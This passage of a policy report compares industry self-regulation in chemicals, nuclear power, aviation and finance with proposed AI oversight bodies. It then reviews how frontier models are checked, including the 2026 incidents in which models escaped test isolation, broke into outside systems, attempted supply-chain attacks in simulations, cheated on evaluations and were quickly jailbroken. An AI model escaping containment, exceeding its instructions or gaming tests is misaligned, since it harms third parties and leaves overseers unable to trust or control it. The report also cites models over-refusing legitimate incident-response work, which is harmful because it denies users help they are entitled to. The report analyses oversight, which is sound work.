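| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, air traffic controllers and others who choose to report | Their own accounts of mistakes and hazards | Anyone, after staff remove the names | Usually nothing, if the mistake was honest |
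| FINRA (brokerage) | Every US brokerage firm, by law | Members' records and conduct | FINRA and its government supervisor; serious penalties become public | Fines, suspension or a permanent bar |

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

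The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities rather than results. One asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

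*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. It used the reports on toxic releases that US factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure from year to year.

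The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals, and to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their size and sector. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, this difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during those years, so the test had little power to detect an effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

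The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The association could truthfully have described this as great progress under Responsible Care, even though members improved no faster after 1990 than before. Other companies did speed up, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to them. King and Lenox did not measure accidents, which are rare and would matter more for a comparison with AI, so members may have become safer in ways that the emissions data don't show.

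Poor performers may have joined because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, a problem economists call adverse selection. Membership made a dirty company look like a clean one, and after an accident the company could argue that it had followed accepted practice. The poor performers that joined did not improve faster than non-members, which counts against the kinder explanation that they joined because they had the most to learn.

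Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash followed this up in 2003 by comparing the programmes of four trade associations. They found signs of adverse selection where an association tolerated members that ignored its code, but not where it was prepared to expel them. Four programmes are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense because a company that expects to be expelled has little reason to join.

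The chemical association later replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry official told the Duke Chronicle (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report gave his research with Lenox some credit for improving the programme. He says the more effective schemes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

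### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends days watching people run the control room, do maintenance and respond to problems. It compares their work with INPO's own standards, which are often stricter than the law, and gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The review is far more demanding than Responsible Care was, because a manager can't pass just by describing a good procedure.

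INPO keeps its plant ratings from the public but lets the industry's chief executives know how their plants compare. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives great weight to this peer pressure. After Three Mile Island, every company knew that another bad accident anywhere could threaten its own plants, so a chief executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues who stood to lose from it. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums, which gives companies a financial reason to improve even if peer pressure doesn't move them.

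The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs both. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years without much effect. The plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then attacked the company's recovery plan, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure evidently worked much better once the company had seen the regulator close its plant.

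Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He attributed this partly to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them, and the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's own effect is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there was no group of similar American plants outside INPO to compare with. But the contrast with Responsible Care led King and Lenox to suggest that an industry body may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no reason to protect it.

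### Aviation: learning about mistakes

A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can help others avoid the same mistake by reporting it, but may fear losing their licence. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited such reports, but many pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the following year and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

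A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it another way. NASA therefore hears about many errors that would otherwise stay hidden. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so the FAA can still punish the worst conduct. The system only identifies problems, and someone else has to make the airlines fix them.

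Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They find that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both, and argue that similar groups could apply AI companies' expertise to new risks without overburdening the companies. They make five recommendations to AI consortia and two to national regulators, so they evidently expect governments to take part, as they did in aviation and nuclear power, where the industry regulated itself alongside an agency that could ground an aircraft or close a plant.

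### Finance: private rules with public approval

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must join FINRA to trade securities for customers in the United States, and it can discipline its members. The industry funds FINRA, whose budget Thomas puts at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

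FINRA writes the rules and the SEC approves them. A minor change takes effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them permanently. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Tierney (2024) found in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* that FINRA has prioritised permanent bars in disciplinary cases where brokers were openly dishonest and harmed investors.

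Government supervision grew over time. According to a Cato Institute article, the SEC's chairman in the 1930s wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". This arrangement proved to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the industry's rules. The system still had serious failures. In 1994 researchers noticed that many dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins high, and the SEC later required more outsiders on the governing board. Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud also went undetected for years.

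Critics of such bodies object to the power they hold. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) supports one for AI, but cites a 2025 article in the same publication that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A federal appeals court limited the power of these bodies in an early ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, holding that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body would probably face the same limit if it tried to put a developer out of business on its own authority.

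### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

American nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions at prices that regulators controlled, so one could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and one that shares a better training safeguard may also reveal how it trains its models. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. A disaster at one AI company could bring restrictions on all of them, which gives them some shared interest in safety, but Meta and OpenAI have much more to gain from each other's troubles than two distant utilities did.

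Companies that compete fiercely can still have an industry body, as brokers do with FINRA. But competition makes voluntary membership and gentle peer pressure less promising. FINRA keeps its members because they can't leave and stay in business.

The lack of settled standards may be a harder problem. INPO's inspectors could draw on decades of experience with reactors, much of it from the US Navy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* finds that AI has no settled science of assessment. Models soon get top scores on the available tests, testers don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. An inspector could still check whether a company had isolated its test computers, but might be unable to tell whether a model would behave well outside the test. A new body would therefore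 do better to start with security and incident reporting than with certificates of safety.

Harm can also cross borders more easily, because anyone can copy an open-weight model to another country overnight, which a utility can't do with a reactor. An American body could not inspect Chinese laboratories, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. A body with early access to every leading model would also have to keep secrets of a kind FINRA never has, and the Council warns that it would become a major target for spies.

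Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether an AI industry body was working. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions. AI has no equivalent record of dangerous behaviour inside laboratories. If careless developers were joining a voluntary body to improve their reputations, the pattern might take years to show up in any data.

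### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

The AI industry already has the beginnings of such a body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* lists the group's aims as identifying good practices, advancing safety research and helping companies share information with governments, academics and one another. The Forum also funds outside research.

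In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing*. They tell each other about weaknesses in their models, such as new ways to get round safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to misuse AI; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. This is valuable because someone who finds a trick that works on Claude will probably try it on ChatGPT. It is also the easiest kind of cooperation, since every member gains from blocking the same attacker.

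The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that this kind of sharing serves a different purpose from incident reporting, and that a single scheme for both could be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. The distinction is sensible because a company may speak more freely to its peers if those conversations don't become evidence for a regulator, just as pilots speak more freely when they report to NASA. But there will be a gap in oversight until someone builds a separate system for reporting incidents to governments.

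The forum therefore does part of what NASA does for aviation and very little of what INPO does for nuclear power. It does not inspect or punish its members. Thomas says it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and notes that xAI had not joined. Members' higher scores on the 2023 White House commitments at least suggest that the forum has not attracted the worst performers.

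In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something stronger, a standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and a board including independent experts and open-source representatives (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Review would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026). Within days the Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

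Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September, the three companies planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remained undefined.

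李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, reports that the authority would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which could make those commitments much easier to check. Its planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations, though these developers could be included later if their models were capable enough.

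The plan borrows FINRA's name and functions but not the features that give FINRA its power. A developer could refuse to join, and one that disliked a finding might be able to leave. The authority could still achieve more than Responsible Care did if it inspected members and published the results. Without a law or a regulator behind it, though, it would be closer to the chemical association than to INPO.

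### A supervised body and the risk to entrants

Thomas proposed a version with legal force in April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency, require developers above a certain size to join an industry body, and fund that body through fees. The agency could recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the body. If, for example, a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological danger, the developer would have to run further tests and reduce the risk before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

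*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) adds a way to deal with an industry body that delays writing rules. The agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, which would give developers a reason to draft a serious rule themselves. The industry body could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas takes as the going rate. Congress does not in practice let civil servants earn that much.

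The main risk is that established developers would write rules that keep others out. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. 李 reports that people in the industry have similar worries about the planned authority, especially for open-weight developers who might have little say in its standards.

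Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance would hardly deter anyone who could afford to build one. If a company spends $2 billion on a model, another $20 million on tests and paperwork adds 1%. Entrants and their investors could also object during public comment, and the agency could reject an unfair rule. The agency would have an easier job than the SEC because it would watch perhaps a dozen members, rather than thousands of brokers.

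This deals well with the direct cost of compliance for companies near the frontier. It also means most startups would never have to join, because they build on other companies' models. But a rule can exclude a competitor even if it costs little to follow. For example, the body might require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. OpenAI could comply by switching off access, but an open-weight developer could not recall the copies people had downloaded. The rule might be justified for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the companies voting for it would also be removing some of their cheapest competition.

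Thomas's July design guards against this better than the April one, which would have given every member firm a board seat. Under the July design, members would elect fewer industry representatives, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. The agency, rather than the industry, would decide which companies had to join. FINRA's own board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even a public majority can drift towards the industry's view as its members acquire new interests. It wants funding from outside the industry for writing the safety standards.

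Some smaller companies would still have obligations without a vote. Under the July design, companies that deploy open-weight models would have to follow the agency's rules but would have no part in the industry body. Thomas would also replace the fees on developers with a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass it on to all their customers, including startups. Startups would then help pay for a body in which they had no vote, though the levy might be small, and spreading it widely would make the body less dependent on any one developer.

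To avoid concentrating so much power in one body, the Cato Institute proposes several specialised ones, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as a cybersecurity body under the government's cybersecurity agency. The government would keep the final say over penalties and blocked releases. A startup with a single-purpose model could then avoid irrelevant tests. However, a general-purpose model might have to satisfy several bodies, and developers might look for the most lenient one, so Cato also wants a common federal minimum standard.

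Thomas accepts that a full version needs legislation, but suggests that the president could begin by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the developers from antitrust claims. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that did not meet the agreed standards, which would give the industry body a real penalty before Congress acted. But Thomas expects the first companies to join to gain an advantage in setting norms that would probably last. Safeguards for entrants would therefore have to be in place from the start, when the leading companies are likely to be the only members.

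## Who checks the developers, and what the 2026 incidents showed

An industry body or a regulator can hold a developer to its promises only if someone can find out what the developer has done. The people who now check frontier models are the developers' own staff, outsiders the developers invite in, and a few government testers who mostly depend on the developers' consent. These arrangements faced an unplanned test in the summer of 2026, when models being evaluated broke into real computer systems outside the companies evaluating them.

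### What a checker needs

Checkers' access determines what they can find out. A tester with the same access as a customer can test a model's safeguards by trying to trick it into giving dangerous help. To learn what the model could do if those safeguards failed, the tester needs a version with them switched off. Finding out whether the company protects its model weights or isolates its test computers requires inspecting its systems and records and talking to its staff.

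Testers need time because a model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 8% of attempts. A tester with time for only ten attempts has a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.92 multiplied by itself ten times). With 36 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. If the model misbehaved only once in a thousand attempts, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

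The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that how capable AI agents appeared depended on how much computing power they could use. A checker with little computing power can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities.

| Checker | Access | Time | Who pays | Who publishes | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything | As long as management allows | The developer | The developer | Yes, if management agrees |
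| Hired auditor or evaluator | What the contract allows | Set by the contract | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer acts on it |
| UK AI Security Institute | What the developer grants | Sometimes only days | The UK government | The institute | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What the developer grants | Set by agreement | The US government | The center, sometimes jointly with the UK institute | No |
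| Review under the 2026 executive order | The model, under confidentiality rules | Up to 30 days | The US government | Officials, who use a classified test | Not under the order itself |

### Internal teams and outside evaluators

Internal teams have the best access but the least independence. Since the summer, OpenAI has used a "blocking alignment evaluation", which tests a model's behaviour before staff can use it internally. This covers the period of internal use, which a test before public release would miss. But OpenAI designs the test and decides what counts as a pass, so the company controls how strict the check is.

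External evaluators test the model, while external auditors assess whether the company's controls work as stated. The 2026 Accord calls for an external "auditor or evaluator", so a company might satisfy it by hiring an expert in hacking tests who never looks at how the company stores its model weights.

Some evaluators publish their own results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly by asking both to attack real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. These figures support OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as a Critical cybersecurity risk, and they let outsiders judge that decision without relying only on the company's tests.

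They reveal less about how independent an evaluator can be, because a high hacking score also suggests a capable product. A better test is whether an evaluator can publish something the developer would rather keep private. In its work at Anthropic, METR published its criticism but had to leave out most of its best evidence.

### Government testers

Government testers don't rely on developers for repeat business, but they usually need a developer's permission to test its models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and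 Microsoft have all submitted models.

The UK institute (AISI) has similar arrangements with several developers, and some of its work goes beyond testing finished models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that companies use to catch misbehaving AI. This work is closer to an audit because it tests one of a company's controls.

Outside evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. But anyone else can download such a model at the same time, so a bad finding would come too late to keep it from the public.

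Testing before a closed model's release can be very brief. On 9 June 2026 Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards at the UK institute, described its work on Anthropic's Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team got harmful answers out of the model within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get its help with multi-step attacks. Davies reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any subject.

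Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and other outsiders had tested Fable 5 before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak (Digital Watch, *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*). That statement and the account of two days of progress towards a jailbreak can both be true. Such progress is a reason to keep testing, but the institute had no power to make Anthropic wait.

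### The 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on reviewing advanced models a week before Davies's post. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). TechTarget noted that the draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, which the final version reduced to 30.

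The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review it describes has several steps:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides.
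- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never count as a covered model. CAISI could still examine it under a separate agreement.

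The order rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence or approval, but TechTarget points out that companies with government contracts may still feel obliged to join.

Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and the White House agreed on one with the leading companies in August. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret two months later, when two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced it. Keeping the hacking test itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. That reason doesn't apply to how long a review takes or what happens after a bad result.

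### The dispute with Anthropic

The administration forced a model off the market ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power. According to the trade publication Capacity, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls.

According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide.

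The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. In his letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. According to MeriTalk, the department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its protections against hacking and cooperate more closely with the government.

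Accounts of the original problem differ. Capacity reported that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos 5, while SiliconANGLE connected the order to the UK institute's work on Fable 5. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak, and argued that recalling models for such flaws would stop almost any frontier release. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted. Within three weeks, officials did obtain stronger safeguards, which the earlier voluntary tests had not produced.

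Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure and wanted a transparent process set out in law. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disliked the case-by-case approach. OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after its own talks with officials. Both companies had reason to prefer a known procedure, since a company can plan for a 30-day review but not for an order that takes effect the same afternoon.

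Five senators made a similar case in their letter of 4 August. They asked what standards the administration used, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that shares in one Chinese developer had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise is weak evidence that customers were switching, but a startup whose product stopped working for more than two weeks would have good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

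### Models that left their tests

The summer's most serious incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one meant only for research, could hack. The models bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's technical report.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face traced the first recovered action to 9 July and cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI made the incident public that month. By the end of July, it had disclosed that the models affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The full technical report followed in late August, almost seven weeks after the first action.

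Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic described four cases in a September assessment, and The Indian Express reported that month that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The UK institute also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI on hacking challenges. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

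| Whose test | What went wrong | When the public learned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models got round the controls isolating them from the internet | July, with a full report in late August | Paused some training; tightened isolation and monitoring; put incident response under central control |
| Anthropic | A configuration error connected models to the internet during supposed simulations | Between 30 July and 9 September | Published an assessment that called the models' behaviour misaligned |
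| Meta | An outside firm's configuration error left a model with internet access | August | Disclosed that the model had made unauthorised changes at another company |
| Google | Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests | September | Confirmed the intrusions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards | 4 August | Contained the incident within about an hour of discovery; changed the security of its tests |

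The institute tested the model under unusually permissive conditions. According to OpenAI, the testers allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and disabled the filters that normally block hacking. The 10 cases in 122 attempts therefore don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. The institute was also unsure how far the model understood that its targets were real.

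Irregular intended its own tests to be isolated, but OpenAI's models reached the internet during those too. Experienced outside testers could evidently make the same kind of mistake as the developers.

### Two readings of the companies' response

The companies' conduct offers some support for self-regulation. They published embarrassing details about their own models, and OpenAI admitted in its report that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI paused some training, delayed Astra and accepted slower research while it improved its security. It also began briefing its board's Safety and Security Committee regularly on the new controls, according to SecurityBrief UK. No regulator appears to have ordered any of this, and OpenAI probably acted faster than a new law could have forced it to.

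But Hugging Face, the victim, had its own records and had already cut off the models. It could have told the public what happened, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent. A developer whose model sabotaged an internal experiment would face no such pressure. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta are somewhat better evidence of candour, though it is hard to know whether the two companies would have made them without OpenAI's.

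The incident also shows why a company's first account is not enough. OpenAI at first understated how many organisations were affected, perhaps because its investigation had only just begun. An outside investigator might have started with the same gaps in its information, but would have had less reason to accept a reassuring answer.

No US federal agency appears to have penalized any of the four companies, although the European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government had acted against Fable 5 within days over a possible weakness, but it announced no similar order after OpenAI's models broke into another company. In their letter, the senators cited the break-in as a dramatic example of the risks from frontier models and said the government "cannot be passive" as such abilities emerge.

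Existing criminal law is poorly suited to cases where a company failed to contain an AI agent. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But the main hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so it works much better against a criminal who directs an agent.

A heavy fine for every escape might not help, because developers run these tests to discover dangerous abilities, and some might respond by testing less or hiding the results. An AI regulator could be lenient about honest mistakes that companies report promptly, as in aviation, and reserve severe penalties for concealing an incident or failing to fix a known flaw. That would require a legal duty to report, and someone with enough access to notice when a company didn't report an incident.

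### What the UK institute found about Astra

After these incidents, the UK's AISI tested whether newer models would behave the same way. It built simulations in which a model could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people download and trust. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

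The simulations put no real company at risk, and they are useful for comparing models because each model has similar incentives and opportunities to misbehave. They are less useful for estimating how often Astra would do this in ordinary work, where the opportunity might be rare and OpenAI's monitoring might catch the behaviour. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a simulation. In July the institute had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a test score can be a misleading guide to what a model would do elsewhere.

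The result still matters because it complicates OpenAI's system card, which describes Astra as much better than Sol at resisting people who try to misuse it. A model can be better at resisting misuse and also more likely to exceed its instructions when nobody is misusing it. A buyer who knew only about Astra's resistance to misuse might give it too much freedom.

The institute published its study 25 days after OpenAI released Astra. Gooding had already publicly described similar behaviour around the time of the release, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The institute could inform the public about the risk, but OpenAI alone decided whether it was acceptable.

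### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed compulsory government checks in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the main duties. Frontier developers would have to have safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

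Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, hours before the White House published the 2026 Accord. A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. No vote took place, so the episode shows little about the bill's support. Josh Hawley, another Republican, called for compulsory testing the same day.

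Cruz argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate hastily. His warning about haste has some merit, since the bill didn't yet have a number. Judges could provide the appeal that Anthropic lacked in June, although they would need technical advice and have to work quickly.

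Cruz said he was working with colleagues from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks. An earlier Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But the bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, as reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

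Warner had introduced a milder proposal in July. The law firm King & Spalding says his Secure AI Act would give the NSA at least 21 days with a new model, but would not require government approval or make the developer fix what the NSA found. A company that refused access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Anthropic spent about a thousand times that much per day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Unless officials set the fine far above the minimum, a leading developer could treat it as a minor expense.

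Neither bill's access rule would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Both require access a set number of days before a model's release, but one of the models involved was an internal research model that OpenAI may never have intended to release. The executive order has the same gap. Enforceable security standards like those in the September bill might have helped by requiring better isolation during development. Evaluators working permanently inside the companies, as Amodei has proposed, might also have helped.

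The reporting deadlines would have made a smaller difference. OpenAI published its first account within 30 days anyway. If the incident counted as an imminent threat, and the 72 hours started when Hugging Face cut off access, OpenAI would have had to report by 16 July. Officials could then have warned other developers to check their own tests before the UK institute's agents reached the internet on 25 July.

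### Delay and the supply of evaluators

Astra gives a rough idea of how long compulsory access would delay a release. OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be dangerous and released it on 3 September. If it had given the model to a federal board on 7 August, a 45-day rule would have delayed the release by 18 days, to 21 September. Handing it over earlier would have shortened the delay, because government testers can work while the company finishes its own tests.

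Delay also gives rivals time to catch up. AISI found that two leading open-weight models from China matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 45-day wait would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of that lead if the developer could otherwise have released the model immediately. Defenders might also lose time, though less if trusted partners could use the model early.

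Safeguards can hinder defenders. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too many of its requests. Testers who look only for dangerous answers will miss this problem, so they also need to check whether models help legitimate users.

A longer review is useful only if enough qualified people are available to do it. The same few organisations, including the UK institute, CAISI, Irregular and METR, appear repeatedly in the public record of frontier testing. People who can find subtle flaws in a frontier model can usually earn far more working for the company that built it. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the 2026 Accord, which will add to the demand for qualified people.

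Adding more testers could create new risks. Each tester needs a secure place to run models with their safeguards off, and the UK institute and Irregular both had trouble containing the models. Warner's July bill would also have required developers to hand over their model weights, giving thieves another copy to target. A legislature could reduce these risks by letting testers work on the developer's own computers, but the testers would then depend on the developer to show them everything they need.

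## What safety obligations cost and which startups pay

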